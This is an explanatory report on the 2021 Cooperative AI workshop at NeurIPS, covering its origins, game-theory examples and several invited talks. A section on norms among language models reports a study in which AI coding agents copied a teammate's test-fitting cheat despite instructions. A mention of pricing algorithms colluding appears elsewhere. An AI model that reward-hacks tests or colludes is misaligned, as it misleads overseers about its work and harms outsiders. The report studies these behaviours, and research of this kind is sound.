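# The Cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS 2021 and its invited talks

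## The case for cooperative AI and the origins of the workshop, 2019 to 2021

Cooperative AI is research on artificial intelligence that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The second Cooperative AI workshop took place online on 14 December 2021 as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest yearly machine learning conferences. The organisers were Edward Hughes of DeepMind, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and UC Berkeley, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, and Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown, both then at Facebook AI Research. The sponsors were DeepMind, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in Toronto, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a new charity.

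The organisers built the day around two problems set out in the statement of aims in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021). The first is how to give AI systems incentives to cooperate, and the second is how to make cooperation work once everybody wants it. Six invited speakers had half an hour each to speak on subjects from bank payments to citizens' assemblies, and all but one recorded their talks in advance. Live question sessions, two poster sessions, a panel and four spotlight talks on the best papers filled the rest of a nearly nine-hour programme.

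### One payoff table, two problems

Both problems appear in a small example from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver can keep left, keep right or push through the middle. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the driver who chooses the row and the second is the payoff to the driver who chooses the column. The numbers are double the payoffs in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle about rational people who end up worse off than they need to be. Here, though, there are two ways to cooperate, keeping left and keeping right.

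| | Keep left | Keep right | Push through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Push through** | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Pushing gives a driver the best score whatever the other driver does: 3 instead of 2 or 0 against a driver who gives way, and 0 instead of −1 against one who pushes. So both push and both get 0. This is the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Yet both drivers would get 2 if both kept left, so the equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, as when both cars keep left. Pareto optimality does not measure fairness. The outcome where one car forces the other into the ditch is also Pareto-optimal, because any change would leave the driver who pushed worse off.

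This is a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Mixed-motive games are a type of general-sum game, in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

Now suppose that anyone who pushes pays a fine of 3. Pushing then brings 0 at best, and a driver does better by tossing a coin between left and right. The fine solves the problem of incentives, the workshop's first theme, but leaves the problem behind its second. Keeping left together and keeping right together are equally good equilibria, and two strangers cannot tell which one the other has in mind. If both toss coins, they match half the time and average 1 instead of 2. They lack a convention, which is one of several workable ways of coordinating that partners have settled on through repeated interaction.

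Many researchers at the workshop study such situations with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number as reward, and gradually shifts its policy (the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes) towards whatever earned more. Two systems that learn on the original table will tend towards pushing. With the fine in place, a pair that trains together will usually settle on one side of the road, depending on chance events early in training. A system from a left-hand pair will then have trouble when it meets one from a right-hand pair. Working well with a partner never met in training is called zero-shot coordination, and the organisers singled it out because it matters for working with people.

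### From a draft paper to a foundation

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* began as a draft in August 2019. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, wrote it with Hughes and six others, nearly all of them at DeepMind. They argued that AI research had been studying the wrong games. Its famous victories, in backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all came in zero-sum games, where one side wins what the other loses and cooperation has no place. Researchers had a good reason to study these games, because in a two-player zero-sum game the strategy with the best guaranteed result is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. But such games are rare. If each of two players has two options and only ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

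Dafoe and colleagues also found that around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. They sorted the papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", so the figures are rough, but the gap would remain even if many papers were misclassified. They added that cooperation depends on vocabularies, precedents and protocols that people set early, so a poor convention among the first AI systems could be hard to replace later.

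The first workshop took place on 12 December 2020, three days before the date on the paper's final draft. Its nine organisers included Thore Graepel of DeepMind, Dario Amodei, who went on to lead the AI company Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Graepel and Dafoe were scheduled to open the day with a talk on the paper (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020, *Cooperative AI*).

James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who works on conflict and cooperation within and between states, spoke that morning on playing games versus designing them. In *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, he separated the problem of reaching a good outcome under given rules from that of changing the rules so that people make better choices. In the narrow road example, agreeing to keep left is play and introducing the fine is design. He thought it was fairly clear how AI could help with play but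 much less clear how it could help with design, and he asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design". Dafoe and colleagues cite his conjecture that design is the harder and more important of the two. The 2021 organisers mostly left design for later. Their statement lists better incentive design for human affairs among the things that might come "in the long run".

On 4 May 2021, Dafoe, Graepel, Hadfield and three co-authors made the case to a general scientific audience in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Its central claim, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), was that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If that is right, it needs separate funding, and the comment also announced a funder, the Cooperative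 AI Foundation. The foundation started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations and now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's entry *Cooperative AI Foundation*. On its page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, GovAI, Dafoe's own centre, credits the paper with bringing in the money.

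This was a small circle. Dafoe, Hadfield, Amodei and the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz had all organised the 2020 workshop, and an early page of the Cooperative AI Foundation lists them as prospective trustees. The first major grant, $500,000 according to the foundation's *Announcements*, went to a Carnegie Mellon laboratory under Vincent Conitzer, another of the organisers, and the Swiss funder added $3 million. Such overlap is not unusual in a young field, but it makes the quick succession of paper, workshop and foundation weak evidence that anyone outside the circle had been persuaded.

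By December 2021 a younger group had taken over, and none of the nine organisers of 2020 sat on the new committee. Dafoe, by then at DeepMind, joined the panel, and Hadfield gave the closing remarks. Graepel appears only as a co-author of an accepted paper. NeurIPS's call for papers, *Cooperative AI* (2021), listed Michael Tomasello of the Max Planck Society among speakers and panelists, but he is not on NeurIPS's final programme (2021).

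### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues break cooperative skill into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and each picks up where the one before it gives out.

Understanding means taking into account what others believe, want and are likely to do. In the paper's example, one researcher wants to work on problem C and hopes for a partner. The other would happily work on C or D, as long as they work together. If the second does not know that the first prefers C, she may choose D to be safe, and both lose, whereas knowing the preference would be enough to prevent this.

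In the Stag Hunt, two hunters may fail to cooperate even if both know the payoffs. Each gets 1 if both hunt stag, anyone who hunts hare gets 0, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) from hunting stag, which is above zero only if *p* exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. A hunter who thinks the chance is even will therefore choose hare. Communication solves this problem, because a hunter who says "stag" and expects to be believed does best by hunting stag.

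Talk fails when interests conflict. Each driver on the narrow road would like to convince the other of his good intentions and then push. A conditional commitment can help. One driver binds himself to keep left if the other does and to push otherwise. The other now gets 2 for keeping left, 0 for pushing and −1 for keeping right, so she keeps left. People make such promises binding with contracts, deposits and reputations. Machines might have further means, such as tamper-proof sensor recordings. A year after the workshop, DeepMind researchers tested communication and commitment in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) report in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that agents cooperated better when they could negotiate, and that sanctions for broken promises helped keep them honest.

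Institutions are the rules and expectations that surround a game. They range from conventions through norms (shared rules about acceptable behaviour, with a response to those who break them) to courts and congestion charges. Even repetition alone can sustain cooperation. Suppose the two drivers meet every morning, and once one pushes, the other never gives way again. Pushing brings 3 once and 0 from then on, while keeping left brings 2 every day. If tomorrow's payoff counts for a fraction *d* of today's, keeping left is worth 2/(1 − *d*) in total. This is at least 3 if *d* is at least one third, so drivers who care even moderately about future payoffs don't need the fine.

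### Why systems that serve their users well might do harm together

The safety argument for cooperative AI starts from alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its user intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, between a person and a machine, and contrast it with the "horizontal" problem among several people whose wishes all count.

Even if the vertical problem were solved and every system did exactly what its user wanted, the users would still want different things, so their systems would meet in mixed-motive games. In some of these games, each system's best action leads to an outcome that is bad for all of them. A car that pushes through the middle serves its passenger perfectly, and an engineer who examined only that car would find no fault, because the waste comes from how the two cars interact. More intelligence of the usual kind would not remove the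 waste, because the drivers in the table already know everything about their situation.

Dafoe and colleagues point to prominent work in social science, including Fearon's, that traces failures of cooperation between rational parties to two sources: the parties lack information about each other, or they cannot make believable promises. Understanding and communication address the lack of information, while commitment and institutions help make promises believable. Cooperative skill can therefore improve safety by helping parties reach an outcome they would both prefer, but it does not help when one party benefits from the conflict.

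The stakes rise as people delegate more important tasks to AI. Dafoe and colleagues discuss pandemic preparedness alongside their traffic examples. Governments hide outbreaks, argue over who pays and break supply agreements under pressure, and failures in preparing for COVID-19 led to millions of deaths. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, later divided the risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The first two correspond fairly well to the two themes of the 2021 workshop.

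The premise most open to doubt is that AI systems will play these games as selfishly as the theory assumes, since developers might simply build them to be friendly. The Cooperative AI Foundation answers this objection in its course unit *Mixed Motive Settings*, arguing that companies have clear financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. It also concedes that the language models of the time were very accommodating, and that no salient social dilemmas among them were causing harm. Its answer is therefore a forecast about incentives, and a reasonable one, since few people would pay for an agent that gives way in every negotiation. But nobody at the 2021 workshop could have pointed to the harm already happening.

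According to the same course unit, the Foundation concentrates on mixed motives partly because commercial incentives are more likely to take care of cases where all agents share a goal. By that reasoning, the half of the workshop on its second theme, coordination among willing agents, least needs charitable support.

### Objections from inside and outside

Dafoe and colleagues spend several pages on what could go wrong with their proposal. People who cooperate better can do so at the expense of everyone else, as criminals do using darkweb reputation systems. Firms also cooperate when they fix prices, and pricing algorithms may learn to collude without exchanging messages. Coercion is a harder problem because it draws on the same skills as cooperation. Understanding someone includes knowing their weak points, and whatever makes a promise credible also makes a threat credible.

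In the game of Chicken, the same commitment can prevent a disaster and coerce the other player. Two drivers race towards each other. If both swerve, they get 1 each; if neither does, they get 0; and if only one swerves, he gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who can visibly lock his steering wheel prevents the crash, because the other now has to swerve, but he also uses a threat to gain the larger payoff. If both drivers can lock their wheels, both may do so and crash.

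Dafoe and colleagues respond with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall. They give three reasons. First, cooperation by definition directly benefits those who cooperate, while any harm to outsiders is indirect. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have prevailed over smaller predatory ones in the course of history, from single cells to states.

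The second ground is the most important, but it holds only if coercive skills spread evenly. If one company or state gets a lead, the others' skills won't cancel out its advantage. Dafoe and colleagues rely here on nuclear deterrence, a single historical case in which luck may have played a part. The historical ground is weak because large structures often grew by conquest, and the losers are not around to be counted among the beneficiaries. To their credit, Dafoe and colleagues present their claim as a hypothesis and go on to ask which skills favour cooperation over coercion. They suggest contracts that need everyone's consent, rather than commitments one side can make alone, and communication channels that a listener is free to ignore. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since made this a funding rule called "differential progress", under which it seeks research that advances cooperative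 skills faster than skills that also serve deception or threats. One of its grants pays for ways to measure coercive capabilities, which the foundation justifies by their overlap with cooperative ones. The rule is sensible, but it can work only if somebody can tell the two kinds of skill apart, which isn't possible in Chicken because they are the same skill there.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had given a spotlight talk at the 2020 workshop, reviewed the *Nature* comment in his weekly *Alignment Newsletter*. He saw three ways the agenda could lower the risk of a global catastrophe. AI systems might avoid traps such as failed bargains and races to commit first. They might become easier to align with one person and better at cooperating with others. Or they might help people and states cooperate to address nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. He favored the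 third because he thought it had the most room for improvement, and he regarded the other two as almost special cases of it.

Shah had doubts about the method the comment promoted, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error while interacting with one another. He found this approach plausible but not obviously right, and suggested that it might work better to train a large language model and then adjust it to be cooperative using human judgments. Companies have since built their chat assistants in roughly this way, and the accommodating models that the Foundation describes are the result. This supports his suggestion but does not settle the question, because the safety argument is about representing a user against somebody else's agent, which is different from being agreeable to that user.

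Andrew Critch was harsher about the same method. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, on a scale he called entirely subjective. He worried that such research mainly helps companies deploy fleets of interacting agents, which may themselves be dangerous. He also expected the area to need no extra attention by 2030. Dafoe and colleagues partly answer this criticism by arguing that cooperative AI is distinct from multi-agent research and should steer that research away from zero-sum contests towards social dilemmas. But they also describe themselves as immersed in reinforcement learning, and the 2021 call for papers listed multi-agent learning as a topic.

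They also warned that without a precise definition the term would gather "an amorphous cloud of meaning". A newcomer to the field later listed the conflicting definitions she had found in *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*. The first three all come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

Very little of this debate appears in the official descriptions of the 2021 workshop. The 2020 statement of aims, which the Cooperative AI Foundation keeps on its site, included a call for research on exclusion, collusion and coercion. The 2021 statement mentions none of them. Its closest reference to safety is half a sentence on "preventing disastrous outcomes (e.g. in traffic)", which the shorter abstract on the conference site, NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI*, leaves out. A researcher could have presented a paper at the workshop without learning that some of the founders saw the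 field as a defence against catastrophe. The Foundation has since addressed safety much more directly. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, it asks how to ensure safety in a world where many different actors have deployed millions of interacting agents.

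## The first session of talks: coordination, human cooperation and bank payments

Bo An, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave the first invited talk, "Learning to Coordinate in Complex Environments". The published NeurIPS programme gives the talk's title but does not describe its content. An's team had worked on coordination four years earlier, when it built an agent that had to decide within a few moves whether its partner was helping.

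### Judging a partner in 25 steps

In 2017 Microsoft ran the Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge, a contest inside Minecraft. The game is a form of Stag Hunt in which two agents chase a pig around a 9-by-9 grid. To catch the pig they have to surround it completely, which often takes both of them, and a catch earns each agent 25 points. An agent can instead walk to an exit alone and collect 5 points. Agents lose a point for every step, and a round lasts at most 25 steps.

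Microsoft supplied the partner, a program that was "Focused" in three rounds out of four, always taking the shortest path to the pig, and moved at random in the rest. If the exit is three steps away, a successful hunt takes ten steps, and a failed one runs until time is up, then leaving earns 2 points, success earns 15 and failure loses 25. Hunting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 27/40, or about 68%. If success depends entirely on having a Focused partner, the initial chance is 75%, only slightly above that threshold, and one strange move by the partner could make leaving the better choice.

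*HogRider* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes how An's team dealt with this. Their agent, also called HogRider, starts by assuming a 25% chance that its partner is random. After every move, it updates that estimate with Bayes' theorem, based on how likely each type of partner was to make the move. A random partner makes each of the three legal moves a third of the time. A Focused partner never leaves the shortest path, so a single stray move should prove that the partner is random. But when the agent was nearly finished, the team discovered that the game misreported the partner's moves about a quarter of the time. With the unmodified theorem, HogRider recognised only 58% of Focused partners and mistook the rest for random ones.

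The team added the chance of a misreport to the formula and limited the factor by which one observation could shift the belief to between one half and two. If a misreport shows each of the three moves equally often, one stray move raises the belief that the partner moves at random from 25% to 100% under the plain theorem, to 57% after the first change and to 46% after both. Overall accuracy rose from 67% to 75% with the first change and to 94% with the second. The second change has no basis in probability theory, so its large benefit probably means that the team's model of the misreports was still partly wrong.

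HogRider learned a separate policy for each type of partner using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action is likely to work in each situation. The full table would have had about four million situations, and 100,000 practice rounds would have taken six days. So the team described situations mainly by distances, which reduced their number to 60,000, and used its own reasoning about the game to fill in the table before training. Filling in the table this way improved the average score with Focused partners by about 11%.

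HogRider won the contest against 80 other teams, with 2.75 points per step to the runner-up's 2.44. Ten doctoral students who played the game averaged 2.15. But the contest left out much of what makes partners difficult. HogRider knew in advance the two types of partner and the probability of each, and its partner never reacted to it. A Focused program would keep hunting even if HogRider had abandoned it in every earlier round. Xiong and colleagues name partners of unknown type as a future problem, which is much closer to the zero-shot coordination the workshop's organisers wanted.

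An's more recent work covers more than cooperation. The abstract of his October 2025 talk covers topics from reinforcement learning to agents built on large language models (Nanyang Technological University, 2025). The university's account of the event includes a competitive example, planning patrols on a map of Singapore to intercept targets that try to escape.

### From relatives to strangers

Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution at the London School of Economics, works on how people came to cooperate. In the abstract for his talk, *Cultural Evolution and Human Cooperation*, he starts from how odd it is that people live peacefully among strangers, which chimpanzees cannot do. He adds that the mechanisms that explain cooperation undermine one another, and that they can also stabilise behaviour that is uncooperative or even harmful to those who practise it.

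*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) covers most of these mechanisms. Kinship is the simplest. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread by helping copies of itself. Reciprocity means helping those who help you, and it works for pairs who meet often, like two drivers on the same road every morning. Neither explains why Muthukrishna could trust a stranger in London to sell him a coffee that wasn't poisoned.

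Reputation can support cooperation even between players who may never meet again, because others can learn what each player did. Economists study this with the Donor Game, in which one player can give up an amount *c* so that another gains a larger amount *b*. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) summarise the theory in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. If players help only those with a record of helping, selfishness cannot spread as long as *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the other player's record. When donors know only one record in ten, *b* must be more than ten times *c*. Reputation therefore tends to weaken as groups grow and donors know a smaller share of the records. Cooperation can also break down because players who help everybody do as well as the careful ones while there are no cheats. They can then become common, which makes cheating advantageous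 again. Under all the rules that remain stable, a player can refuse to help a cheat without damaging their own reputation.

Norms backed by punishment can work among people who know nothing about each other. In Muthukrishna's example, ten people get $10 each and may put any of it into a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each gets $30. But a dollar in the pool returns only 30 cents to its giver, so one person who gives nothing while the others give everything ends up with $37. In experiments in rich Western countries, people start by giving about half, and contributions then fall towards zero. They recover if players can pay to punish each other, but players prefer to let others pay, and those who are punished may take revenge. Appointing a leader who punishes with tax money avoids both problems.

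### Bribery as a form of cooperation

Muthukrishna sees corruption as cooperation within a small group that undermines cooperation in a larger one. A leader who gives his daughter a government contract is cooperating with his family, a manager who hires a friend is returning favours, and a bribe is a deal that suits both parties. Cooperation in these small groups is older than the modern state and easier to sustain.

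He tested the idea with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich in an experiment published in 2017. They recruited 274 people in Canada to play a pool game in groups of four to seven, with a leader who could punish players. In the bribery version, players could also offer some of their ten points to the leader, who chose whether to punish each player, accept the offer or do nothing. The instructions avoided the word "bribe", and the software picked a new leader every round so that nobody could build a reputation. The researchers varied how many points every member received for each point in the pool (0.3 or 0.6) and how many points a leader could take away for each tax point spent on punishment (one or three).

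Allowing bribes cut contributions by 25% on average and reversed the effect of a leader's power. Without bribes, theory and earlier experiments suggest that strong leaders are better for the group, because they can make people contribute. With bribes, strong leaders were about twice as likely as weak ones to accept them, and where the pool had low returns, they enriched themselves at the group's expense. Leaders had an incentive to accept bribes because they received a full point from each point given as a bribe, but only 0.3 from each point contributed to the pool.

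Transparency, the usual remedy, had mixed results. When leaders were strong or the pool paid well, showing players what the leader did raised contributions, though not to the level of the game without bribes. When leaders were weak and the pool paid poorly, revealing all of the leader's actions made no difference, and revealing only the leader's own contribution reduced contributions further. Muthukrishna's explanation is that transparency shows people what others really do, and if others contribute little and pay bribes, people conclude that it would be foolish to behave differently.

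The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the 25% is good evidence about this game. It is weaker evidence about countries, since the players were about 21 years old on average, lived in Canada and earned 15 cents a point. Leaders who had lived in more corrupt countries took bribes somewhat more often, while those with only family roots in such countries took them less often. For cooperative AI, the experiment supports the concern about collusion that Dafoe and colleagues had raised. It also shows that adding an enforcer can fail, because players can make deals with the enforcer too.

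### Norms among language models

Edward Hughes, who moderated the questions to Muthukrishna at the workshop, later worked with Aron Vallinder on a study in which language models played the Donor Game. They thanked Muthukrishna for discussions in the paper. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns as donor and recipient over twelve rounds. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity, but a donor could see what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After each game the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations.

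Vallinder and Hughes tested three models, all from 2024. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew more generous over the generations, though they succeeded in only three of five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash made little progress, and GPT-4o became less generous in all five of its runs. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't get started in a group whose initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, but the pattern fits the general theory that being generous is worthwhile only if enough others are generous too.

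They then let donors punish a recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups punished in fewer than one encounter in a thousand but still ended richer, while Gemini's punished in one out of seven and ended much poorer. So the same institution helped one population and hurt another, much as Muthukrishna would predict. Newer models have since replaced these, and every group consisted of copies of a single model, so the ranking matters less than the finding that such differences exist and that testing a model on its own would miss them.

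*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines part of Muthukrishna's claim, that social learning can stabilise bad behaviour. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

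Vaid then varied the label. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. A teammate's warning worked well against an unlabelled cheat, with 20% of agents then cheating, but 82% cheated when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, one planted cheat spread from neighbour to neighbour until 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

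This resembles the failure of transparency in the bribery game, and Vaid draws on the same psychology, in which people follow what they see others do. A simpler possible explanation is that the cheat was the only code in view that passed, so it showed agents a method as well as a norm. Both probably played a part, since the effect of the labels is evidence of a norm and the copying of rejected cheats is evidence of a method. This is also not a mixed-motive game, because an agent that cheats does not gain at a teammate's expense. The experiments are about how norms spread, and they don't show whether agents would keep to a norm that went against their own interests.

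The result also depends on the model. Vaid ran 14 of the 17 experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models or set-ups. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues from the same year in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The cheating also did not always persist. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others, but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

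### Banks that wait for each other's money

The third speaker, Pablo Castro of Google Brain, presented *Estimating Policy Functions in Payment Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, joint work with the Bank of Canada on how much money banks should set aside each morning for their payments to one another. Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021) had published the research that February in a working paper of almost the same title. Every five days, Canada's system for large payments handled a value equal to the country's annual output.

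A bank's clients ask it to make payments throughout the day, and it can pay only from liquidity, the money it has available. It can get liquidity from the central bank in the morning by pledging securities, which is costly, or wait for payments from other banks and use that money. Waiting annoys clients, and a bank that is still short in the evening has to borrow at a higher cost. In the main version of the model, a dollar of morning liquidity costs 0.1, delaying a dollar of payments costs 0.2 per period, and a dollar borrowed in the evening costs 0.4.

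Castro and colleagues work through a day with two periods and two banks. Bank A has nothing to pay in the first period and 0.15 in the second. Bank B has to pay 0.15 and then 0.05. Money that arrives in one period is available in the next. Since A pays nothing early on, B cannot count on any incoming money, and three of its options cost the following:

| B's morning liquidity | Cost of liquidity | Cost of delay | Cost of evening loan | Total |
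|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

B therefore sets aside 0.20. Its first payment gives A exactly the 0.15 that A needs later, so A sets aside nothing and pays nothing. This is the only equilibrium. It is unequal, but no other arrangement would lower the total cost, so cooperation could not improve it. The example tests whether selfish learners can find an equilibrium.

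Each bank's policy was a small neural network that picked one of 21 levels of liquidity. Neither network had any information that another bank existed. In 50 separate training runs of 50 days each, both banks came close to the best choices, 0 and 0.20.

To model a realistic day, the team used hourly payments between two unnamed Canadian banks on 380 business days. There is no known exact formula for the equilibrium with twelve periods. Both learners started by setting aside about half of their collateral and then cut back. Their costs stopped falling after about 60 days of training, but they did not settle on a single choice. For comparison, the team used a computer to search every combination of choices for each day and find the one with the lowest joint cost. A planner in charge of both banks would choose that combination, but it need not be an equilibrium. If the learners' costs stay above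 this benchmark, the cause may be poor learning or the fact that each bank considers only its own costs. In the talk's abstract, the team appropriately claims an optimal policy only for the simple case, and claims only that the agents learn to reduce costs in the complex one. The working paper's conclusion that both agents minimise their costs goes further than the evidence.

Castro and colleagues found that if delay costs less than morning liquidity, bank A learns to hold back and wait for B's money. The banks then face a problem of cooperation. In a case the paper does not work out, delay costs 0.05 and each bank has to pay the other 1 in the first period and nothing later. If one bank sets aside the full 1, it pays 0.1, and the other can set aside nothing and pay only 0.05 for the delay. If both set aside nothing, both have to borrow and each pays 0.45. This is the game of Chicken. If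 the banks may also choose amounts in between, every split that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium with the same total cost, and each bank wants the other to provide more. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem, a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties' preferences conflict. Banks that learn by trial and error may reach one of these equilibria, but there is no reason to think the split will be fair.

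The training was also unlikely to reveal any tacit agreement between the banks. Castro and colleagues mention a study in which pricing algorithms needed an average of 500,000 rounds to learn to collude, whereas their banks trained for 100. The researchers also left out features that matter in practice, such as payments that a bank cannot split, loans between banks during the day and a third bank.

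A journal version of the paper came out in 2025, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, later published a related paper on AI agents for cash management. Castro and colleagues had expected banks to try learning algorithms for this task, and they wanted regulators to know beforehand how the algorithms would behave when they interacted.

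## The second session of talks: citizens' assemblies, conventions and shared data

Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave the fourth invited talk, on citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly chosen residents to discuss a policy question and recommend an answer. Two recent assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. In the abstract for *Democracy and the Pursuit of Randomness*, Procaccia says he will describe algorithms for choosing the members and the practical problems he met with Panelot, his team's open-source system for running those algorithms. Of the invited talks, this one probably came closest to Fearon's idea that AI might help people design better rules. But the algorithms only choose the members, and other people still decide what the assembly discusses and what happens to its advice.

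### Quotas and equal chances

Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and usually only 2 to 5% accept. Graduates accept more often than others, so a simple random draw from the volunteers would select too many graduates. Organisers correct for this with quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. But quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance. If 8 women and 2 men volunteer for a panel of one woman and one man, drawing evenly within each group gives each man a 1/2 chance of a seat and each woman a 1/8 chance, and no lottery can give every woman more than 1/8.

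The fairest lottery is harder to identify when there are several quotas. Suppose the ten volunteers are six women and two men with degrees, and one woman and one man without. The panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. A graduate woman can then serve only with the man who has no degree, and a graduate man only with the woman who has none.

In his lecture slides, *Sortition* (2025), Procaccia describes a greedy algorithm that fills the seats one at a time. It draws from whichever group has the fewest volunteers left per seat it still needs, and starts again if it can't complete the panel. Leximin, the algorithm behind Panelot, assigns probabilities to whole panels instead. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. If *p* is the probability of a panel with a graduate woman, each graduate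 woman has a chance of *p*/6 and each graduate man has a chance of (1 − *p*)/2. Both chances are 1/8 when *p* is 3/4, and any other value gives one of the two groups a lower chance.

| Chance of selection | Greedy algorithm | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Each graduate woman | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Each graduate man | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| Woman without a degree | 43.8% | 25% |
| Man without a degree | 56.3% | 75% |

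A real assembly has far too many possible panels to list. The method in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then looks for the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it and repeats. When no panel would help, the lottery is provably as fair as any lottery over all the panels.

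They compared Leximin on ten real assemblies with Legacy, the method previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser. In eight of the ten, at least one volunteer had about a 0.33% chance or less of being selected under Legacy. The lowest chances under Leximin ranged from 2.4% to 32.5%. In the largest case, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the lowest chance rose from at most 0.03% to 2.6%, while the average was 6.4%. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a smaller chance under Legacy than the lowest chance under Leximin. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had chosen more than 40 panels with the new method.

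### Trust, lies and missing volunteers

Ten days after the paper came out, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), made two objections. First, quotas cannot repair a biased pool, because graduates who volunteer may think differently from graduates who don't. Second, few citizens can understand the algorithm, so it weakens trust and gives organisers another way to control the outcome. The post proposed dropping quotas and leaving a seat visibly empty for everyone who declines. At the usual response rates, an assembly of 150 would have three to eight people in the room. The author hoped the embarrassment would push organisers to offer proper pay, childcare and real powers.

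Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia answer the second objection fairly well in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*. They propose publishing a numbered list of 1,000 valid panels and drawing the three digits of the winning number with lottery machines. A volunteer who appears on 70 of the panels can see that she has a 7% chance of being selected. In 11 real cases, the best lottery of this kind lowered the smallest chance of any volunteer being selected by at most 0.21 percentage points. Organisers held such a draw in Michigan in 2020, and others followed in Colorado and Germany in 2023. The public can check the draw, but most people still have to trust the computation that produced the list.

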